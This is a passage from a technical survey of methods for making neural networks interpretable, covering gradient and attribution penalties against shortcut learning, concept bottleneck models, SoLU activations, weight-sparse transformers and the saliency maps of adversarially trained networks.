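$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

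where ŷ_nk is the network's probability for class k and y_nk marks the correct class. The first term is the usual cross-entropy and the last is weight decay. The middle term squares the input gradient wherever the mask is 1. It sums the log probabilities over all classes, which rules out the escape through overconfidence.

Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on the relevant inputs instead. They decided against it because a relevant input can rightly have a small gradient when the example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows beforehand how large the gradient should be.

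Suppose a network has to tell 7s from 1s, and every training image has a patch in the corner, bright for 7s and dark for 1s. We can describe each image with two numbers, s and c. The value of s runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the pen strokes look like a 7, while c is 1 for a bright patch and −1 for a dark one. The network computes a score S and gives "7" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)). With two classes, the gradient inside the penalty is (1 − 2p) times the derivative of S. The table compares two networks on a training 7 with s = 0.5 and c = 1, when the mask covers the patch and λ₁ is 0.01.

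| | Patch network, S = s + 3c | Stroke network, S = 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "7" | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Loss before the penalty | 0.030 | 0.079 |
| Penalty, before weighting | 7.98 | 0 |
| Loss after the penalty | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Probability of "7" if the patch is dark | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The patch network has the lower loss unless the penalty is added with λ₁ above about 0.006. The stroke network then has the lower loss, and it also recognises a 7 with the wrong patch.

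The usual way to choose λ₁ is to take the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, that value may be zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about equal in size. In their test, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference.

Their main image experiment, Decoy MNIST, is a larger version of the patch example. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the training images but 55 per cent on the test images, compared with 96 per cent on digits without squares. With a mask over the squares, test accuracy returned to the normal level.

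In a second experiment, the researchers added four measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that the flower data also predicted the diagnosis. Networks trained without a mask had an average accuracy of 92 per cent, which fell to 81 per cent when the researchers removed the flower data from the test set. Networks trained with a mask over the flower data were almost equally accurate with and without it.

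Only some of the training examples need masks. On tiny artificial images that either of two rules could classify perfectly, networks trained without masks always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5 per cent of the data, made them learn the other rule. When every training batch included masked images, 50 were enough.

### Finding several models without annotations

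When nobody knows which inputs are suspect, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of networks, each with a different basis for its predictions. They train the first network normally and compute its input gradients. For each example, they add to the mask every input whose gradient is at least, say, 67 per cent as large as the largest one. They then train a second network with this mask, add the inputs with the largest gradients in that network, and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert inspects the resulting networks and picks one.

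On the artificial images, the first network used one rule and the second used the other. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, which was the correct result because there was no third rule. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already reached normal test accuracy, although some gradients had returned to the grey squares by the last round. On the flower data, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the first. Choosing by training accuracy would therefore have selected the worst network, so the method depends heavily on the expert's judgement.

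### A feature can matter where its gradient is zero

The patch network can avoid the penalty if its score uses 3h(c) instead of 3c, where h rises from −1 to 1 as c goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and is flat elsewhere. Two ReLU units can compute h. Every training image has c = 1 or c = −1, where h is flat, so the gradient with respect to the patch is zero and so is the penalty. The loss returns to 0.030, below that of the stroke network at any λ₁, and the network still misclassifies a 7 with a dark patch. Training won't necessarily find this solution, but nothing in the loss discourages it.

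Other researchers have made gradients misleading on purpose. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* describes earlier work that combined a network with a second, "facade" model. The predictions hardly changed, but the facade determined the gradient explanation.

One remedy is to change the masked inputs substantially during training. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) treats the mask as a description of what an attacker may alter, and trains the network to keep its prediction under the worst such alteration. In the example, darkening the patch would immediately expose the network with the flat function. In a comparison of seven methods on four datasets, this approach outperformed all earlier ones, and adding a light gradient penalty improved it further. The drawback is the computation required, because one version has to search for the worst alteration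 at every step and the other, which computes guaranteed bounds, scales poorly to large networks.

### Attribution priors and expected gradients

The other remedy is to penalise a better attribution than the gradient. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, write the loss in a general form:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

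Φ is any differentiable attribution method, and Ω is any differentiable function of the attributions. Ω is called an attribution prior because it expresses a belief, held before training, about what the attributions should look like. The mask penalty is the special case in which Φ is the gradient and Ω sums the squared gradients inside the mask.

Integrated gradients would be a natural choice for Φ, since it handles flat regions, but it needs a baseline image and between 20 and 300 gradient computations per explanation. Erion and colleagues introduce expected gradients, which uses the training examples themselves as baselines:

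$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each sample requires one gradient, computed at a random point on the line from a random training example x′ to x. A single sample gives a very rough attribution, but the errors average out over the many repetitions during training. One sample per example was enough in the image experiments.

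Expected gradients would show that the network with the flat function relies on the patch. If half the training images have dark patches, half the lines run from c = −1 to c = 1 and cross the steep part of h. These lines give the patch an attribution of 6 and the others give it 0, so its average is 3. The strokes get only 0.5 if s averages zero over the training data.

Erion and colleagues tested three priors, none of which requires anyone to say which individual features are right or wrong.

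The smoothness prior adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. Erion and colleagues first divide each attribution map by its standard deviation so that the network can't lower the penalty just by scaling its attributions down. On CIFAR-10 the maps became visibly smoother, and under heavy random noise the network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 per cent. A weaker penalty kept clean accuracy at 92.5 per cent but gave a small gain under noise, and the same penalty on plain gradients also gave a small gain.

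For known relations between features, the prior is

$$\Omega = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

where φ̄_i is the average size of feature i's attribution over the dataset and W_ij is the strength of the known connection between features i and j. Erion and colleagues used it to predict how the tumour cells of 218 leukaemia patients would respond to 145 drugs, with a published network of gene interactions supplying W. Over ten training runs, predictions were significantly better than those of an ordinary network (p = 0.002). A randomly rewired gene network gave no significant improvement, so the benefit came from the biology and not from extra regularisation. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly either, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that the choice of attribution matters.

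The sparsity prior rewards a high Gini index of the average attributions. In the test, networks predicted ten-year survival from 118 medical features after training on only 100 patients, and the experiment was repeated on 200 random samples. Networks trained with this prior were more accurate and sparser than those trained with penalties on weights or gradients. The greater sparsity is partly to be expected, because it was measured with the same Gini index that the prior optimises, but this does not affect the accuracy result.

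### Penalising a contextual decomposition

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses contextual decomposition, which attributes a network's output to groups of features. For a chosen group, such as the pixels of a patch, it splits the activations at every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a remainder γ. At the output, β + γ equals the class scores, and β is the group's contribution. The penalty is the absolute difference between the softmax of this β and a user-supplied target. Because the calculation runs forwards through the network, training needs no second derivatives.

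The main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a colourful patch stuck next to them and none of the malignant ones did, so an ordinary network learned to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by their colour and penalised their contribution to the network's predictions.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
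|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but it beat the much simpler step of leaving out the patched images by only 0.01. The gradient penalty's poor result isn't a fair measure of that method, because memory limits restricted Rieger and colleagues to small batches and little tuning.

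Rieger and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits shows the method's advantage more clearly. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test images had the colours inverted. No mask can separate colour from shape, because both belong to the same pixels, so they penalised the contribution of individual pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2 to 31 per cent, while penalties on gradients and expected gradients did no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On Decoy MNIST, where a mask works, all three methods reached 97 to 99 per cent.

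Rieger and colleagues said that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory to run on the skin images. Erion and colleagues reran the comparison and found that expected gradients, their own method, was faster and used less memory when the whole network was trained. They attribute the earlier result to Rieger and colleagues freezing most layers and computing those layers' part of the attributions in advance.

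### Correlated features and faulty masks

A penalty on one feature does not stop the network from using another that carries the same information. Rieger and colleagues show this with records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly recommended prison for 47 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants. Hiding race from the network left these rates at 44 and 23 per cent, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. When Rieger and colleagues instead encouraged the network to use race together with the other features, the rates fell to 39 and 20 per cent.

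Masks, which mark the irrelevant regions of each example, are also laborious to make, according to *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. Automatic rules for making them introduce errors. The rule for finding patches in the skin images looked for regions that differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone, so it could mark a darker patient's skin as a patch. Rieger and colleagues themselves warn that wrong explanations will produce a wrong model.

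Some shortcuts have no specific location in the input. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that training with masks improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. However, the networks whose attributions moved furthest towards the expert's regions did not reliably generalise best. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be a region that someone could outline.

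### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues compared penalties on medical images with planted shortcuts. They added a black circle, like the view through a microscope, to some melanoma images, and a timestamp to some images of diseased digestive tracts. The test images had the artefact in every class. Besides the mask penalty, they tested RR-ClArC, which finds the direction in which a hidden layer's activations differ between images with and without the artefact, and penalises the gradient along that direction. This only requires labelling each image as having the artefact or not, so it also works for artefacts that nobody can outline, such as a change in brightness.

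| Penalty | Accuracy, skin images with circle | Accuracy, digestive tract images with timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 62% |
| Gradient penalty with exact masks | 51% | 82% |
| RR-ClArC | 76% | 96% |

Both penalties clearly changed the networks' behaviour, but much of the damage from the black circle remained with the gradient penalty, even when the masks were perfect.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) asked in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* whether networks with better explanations also behave better. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background and a tint over the whole image. They then compared two ways of using masks that mark where the clothes are. One adds penalties that push attributions onto the clothes, and the other trains the network on extra images with everything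 but the clothes removed.

The attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the cut-out clothes raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. It worked best against corner squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less well against the colour cast, which remains on the clothes after they are cut out.

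Explanations also improved most for methods based on gradients, the kind the penalties had trained, and improved less and less consistently for LIME and other methods that test the network by altering the image. In one case, which combined all the objectives and used a corner square that matched the label 95 per cent of the time, accuracy rose and the maps shifted onto the clothes, but their measured faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanation had changed more than the network's behaviour. The images were small and artificial, and the results may differ for naturally occurring shortcuts.

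Dembinsky and colleagues also chose each penalty's weight by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, which a hospital with biased data would not have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recreated the harder situation, where data is scarce and the validation set also contains a strong shortcut. Methods based on explanations, including RR-ClArC, generally did better than two standard methods that do not use them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which also works by changing the training data, was the most consistent. It alters images until the network changes its decision and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If the class is the same, it adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. But choosing settings was unreliable for the methods in general, because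 very few validation images broke the link between shortcut and label.

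## Constraints on the features inside the network

RR-ClArC goes beyond the input by penalising a direction in a hidden layer. Other methods constrain the hidden units themselves so that people can say what each unit represents or trace how units interact.

### Concept bottlenecks

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that must base their predictions on the same concepts. The first part, g, turns an image x into k scores, one for each named concept. The second part, f, computes the prediction f(g(x)) from those scores alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one layer to k units and added a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. The training images therefore need concept annotations as well as labels.

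Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and f to the true concept values, separately. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the scores that g produces. Joint training fits both at once:

$$\min_{f,g}\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Here c_ij is the true value of concept j in image i, L_Y is the loss on the final prediction, L_Cj is the loss on concept j, and λ is again the weight of the added term.

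One test used 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Birds misclassified | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
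| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the sequential version also matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. An ordinary network has no concept units, so the last figure in its row comes from linear models that Koh and colleagues trained afterwards to read the concepts from its layers. These models made about three times as many errors as the bottleneck, which is a good reason to include the concepts during training if someone already knows which ones matter.

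A user can also overwrite a concept score and watch the prediction change. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error in the predicted grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independently trained networks improved the most, because f had been trained on true concept values. However, the corrections came from the dataset's annotations rather than from a radiologist working with the network, and the bird experiment assumed that people never misidentify a concept.

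Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background in the training images, then changed the pairing in the test images. The ordinary network misclassified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck networks misclassified 48 to 50 per cent. Species with different backgrounds share concepts such as a black wing, so the background is a less reliable guide to the concept than to the species. An error rate near one half is still high, and the protection depends on the choice of concepts.

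### Leakage through the concept units

A unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information. Suppose the bone-spur unit gives a score of 3 when the spurs are small and 5 when they are large. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, so both correctly indicate that spurs are present. But f can use the difference between the scores to make the grade depend on the size of the spurs, which is called leakage. The extra information could also be which hospital took the x-ray, and the explanation would still mention only bone spurs.

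The concept loss does little to prevent this. With cross-entropy, a score of 3 gives a loss of 0.049 and a score of 5 gives 0.007, so at λ = 0.01 the difference adds only 0.0004 to the total loss. Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a doctor rightly confirmed a small spur, moving the score from 3 to 5 would change the grade, even though the confirmation gave the network no new information about the concept.

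Some of Koh and colleagues' results may reflect leakage. Replacing the concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error of an x-ray network trained jointly with λ = 0.01. The jointly trained bird network was the most accurate of the bottleneck networks, but correcting its concepts did not improve it. Corrections worked better when f received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, although this version misclassified 22.4 per cent of the birds instead of 19.9. Leakage would explain both changes, because probabilities leave less room for extra information. Koh and colleagues' own explanations are that the probabilities may have made training harder and that their rule for choosing replacement scores was arbitrary. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also uses λ = 0.01 for the birds and warns that results depend heavily on this weight.

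Independent training does not reward g for leaking information, because g receives no feedback from the final prediction. However, it lowers accuracy whenever the list of concepts is incomplete. Koh and colleagues considered adding a direct connection from the image to the prediction to make up for missing concepts, but that connection might also carry information about the listed ones, in which case correcting a concept's score would no longer fully control that concept's effect on the prediction.

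Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, leaves room for unnamed features from the start. It replaces one of an image network's normalisation layers with a layer that works in two steps. The whitening step transforms the layer's outputs so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Rotating whitened outputs leaves them white, so the method is free to choose the rotation, and it picks the one that makes example images of each concept activate that concept's axis most strongly:

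$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_{j} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j^{\top}\psi(x) \qquad \text{subject to } Q^{\top}Q = I$$

X_j is a set of n_j example images for concept j, ψ(x) is the whitened output and q_j is column j of the rotation Q. Training alternates between this step and minimising the usual loss. The examples can come from a separate collection, so nobody has to annotate every training image, and Chen, Bei and Rudin found little or no loss of accuracy. But predictions also pass through the unnamed axes, so the named concepts explain only part of each prediction. Whitening does not exclude leakage either, because it removes only linear relations. For example, a quantity that is symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with its own square, even though the square depends on it.

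### Language models built on concepts

Nobody can list in advance every concept a language model needs. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with eight billion parameters that combines named concepts with others it learns by itself. The model can trace each token it generates (a word or part of a word) to concepts, parts of the prompt and training data. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports that its performance is within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

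Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists concepts that nobody had defined, including British spelling, typing errors, broken Unicode characters and the word "you" in six languages. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses the concepts to control the model. When a prompt led the model to produce instructions for an explosive device, the company identified the concepts behind the output and suppressed them while the model was running, which steered it away from the instructions.

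A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* objected that a loss that aligns units with labels may make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. The suppression example partly answers this, because removing the concepts changed the output, but it does not show that the concepts account for the rest of the output. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) state a stricter condition, that the prediction must not change while the concepts stay fixed, whatever else changes. A leaky bottleneck can fail this test if concepts count as fixed whenever their yes-or-no values stay the same. Steerling also has what Guide Labs describes as a small correction term, which improves the reconstruction of the model's internal state, and any information in that term is not assigned to a named concept.

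The constraint's effect on capability is hard to measure from outside, because the release doesn't include the training code and a comparison with models trained on other data mixes several differences together. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as training compute grew a thousandfold, but the constraint could still reduce capability at every size. Barbiero and colleagues made a more direct comparison, between a concept-based model and an equivalent one without concepts, and found equal performance. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people have designed models and is not inevitable.

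### Neurons that respond to one class

A cheaper idea is to make units specialise without telling them in what. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested a simple form of specialisation in image classifiers, using the selectivity index

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}} + \epsilon}$$

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, μ_rest is its average activation for the other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs has an index of 1. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average index from the loss, so a positive α raises selectivity and a negative one lowers it.

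An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Lowering the index to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent. At 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than in the ordinary network, and it fell below that level only when the index was under about 0.10. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the normal level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy was only about 25 per cent.

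The penalty might have lowered the selectivity of single units only by spreading each class over several units, so that a weighted sum of them was still selective. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

Units that respond to a single class are among the easiest to label, and researchers often present them as an explanation of how a network works. But a network can classify just as well without most of these units, so a list of its labelled units may leave out what its accuracy depends on. Making more units easy to label can also reduce accuracy.

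The experiment provides less evidence about other kinds of label. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so it has a low class selectivity index even though what it detects is easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos did not ask people whether the altered networks were easier or harder to understand, and they tested only image classifiers.

### Softmax linear units

In language models, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Features then share neurons and interfere with each other, but the interference is rare if any given text involves only a few of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Their function, SoLU, multiplies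 each value in a layer by its softmax, the share it receives when exponentials convert all the layer's values into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Large values suppress smaller ones, so a feature concentrated on one neuron survives better than a feature spread over many. Used alone, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. A layer of four neurons shows what each step does to two features of equal strength:

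| | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Feature spread over four | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to less than half the strength of the other. LayerNorm then restores it, so the next layer receives both at equal strength.

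To judge whether a neuron was interpretable, some of the researchers looked at about 20 text passages on which it fired strongly. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations, and they did not know which model the neuron came from. In models of 1 to 40 layers, SoLU and the extra LayerNorm together raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. That is a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 tested from each model, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the model with neither and the model with both, so part of the gain did not come from SoLU.

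Each final model performed as well as an ordinary model whose size was within 5 per cent of its own, and training slowed by less than 1 per cent.

Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to see and others harder. They inspected activations before the LayerNorm, where features not represented by single neurons look negligible. In an informal check, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. They warned that someone who looked only at the readable neurons could falsely believe they had found every feature.

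They also later lost confidence in the measure. A neuron's strongest activations may share a theme when its weaker ones do not, and an architecture that favours strong, uniform activations can raise the score without giving each neuron a single meaning. The rise from 35 to 60 per cent therefore shows that more neurons have a recognisable main theme, but not that those neurons are understood.

### Networks with very few connections

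Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrain the connections between units instead of their activity. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

After each ordinary training update, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This gives exact control over the number of nonzero weights, which a penalty on their size would not. They start with all the weights and gradually lower the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. The models also keep only about a quarter of their activations at each point, a much milder restriction.

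The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can do the task by itself:

1. Give every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads or writes a value, a switch that is either on or off.
2. Replace the activation of every switched-off node with its average over the training data.
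3. Train the switches, with the weights frozen, to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by counting the connections remaining in each circuit. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the whole model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

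The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Python strings can open with a single or double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. An early layer computes two values for each token. One detects a quotation mark and is positive for both kinds of opening mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

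Another circuit, which counts how deeply lists are nested, allowed a stricter test. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the threshold separates them. If the nested list runs to twenty tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should misclassify it as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does fail this way on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size.

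These were favourable cases because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They spent about a day on each, and could interpret only part of the computation in the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of comparable capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. For a model of fixed size, more sparsity makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review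 from November 2026, describes the same barrier.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A search for the smallest part of a model that can do a task may find a method the full model does not use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but on one of the three tasks the advantage was slight and some sparse models lacked it.

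Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found circuits of about 30 nodes that were right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, which suggests that the search can assemble a solution from parts that do something else.

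Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. The search for a circuit used only sentences with one male and one female name. In those sentences, a circuit can find the right pronoun from the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right in 81 per cent of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second method. Yet the search often produced a circuit that failed on almost all of these same-gender sentences.

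Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although these would have been much larger. The finding weakens the claim about circuit size more than the account of nested lists, which Gao and colleagues had checked on the unpruned model.

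In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, record where in a text the model's predictions change and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply must undo at most 25 per cent. The rule must also cover no more than half of the text, since otherwise "everywhere" would pass.

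| Model | Weights with a rule that fits the original text | Weights with a rule that holds reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages count only non-zero weights. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Between those two, sparsity raised the share of explained weights about sixfold. The drop between the columns shows how easily a language model finds a rule that fits by chance, especially for dense models. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the figures by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

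Even in the best case, about 85 per cent of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may need rules that this method cannot express, since its rules test only nearby tokens and cannot refer to meaning. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and does not describe what it computes.

Because sparse training takes so much compute, researchers are also looking for ways to get sparse circuits without it. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers behind the original method describes the need for special training as a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. Gao and colleagues themselves trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark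 and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead breaks the weights of an already trained dense model into sparse parts.

Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained afterwards to untangle a model's activations. They used those neurons to trace circuits directly. This removes one reason to change the training, but a circuit with few neurons is still hard to read if those neurons have several meanings.

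## What adversarial training does to saliency maps

Adversarial training is meant only to make a network resist attack, so any change in its saliency maps is a side effect. Researchers often call the resulting robust networks "more interpretable", a label that covers several different properties measured in their experiments. Robust networks do well on some of these properties and badly on others, and their accuracy falls by anywhere from half a percentage point to more than twenty.

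### Appearance

The first evidence came from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients of robust networks matched what a person sees in the image much better than those of ordinary networks. Such gradients are called perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues expected this because people ignore tiny changes to pixels and adversarial training makes a network ignore them too, so the network's remaining features should be closer to the ones people use.

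The best level of robustness has to be measured, because it can't be judged from pictures of the maps. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared each input gradient with the direction in which a small change would make the image more typical of its dataset. It scored the match with LPIPS, a measure designed to agree with human judgements of how similar two images look. On CIFAR-10, the match improved as networks became more robust, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, under all three methods of making the networks robust. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment. Anyone who uses adversarial training to improve saliency maps therefore has to tune the perturbation budget.

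Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial dataset in which the label is 1 or −1. Suppose one strong feature equals the label in 95 per cent of the examples, and 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which cuts accuracy to 0.1 per cent. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without the attack.

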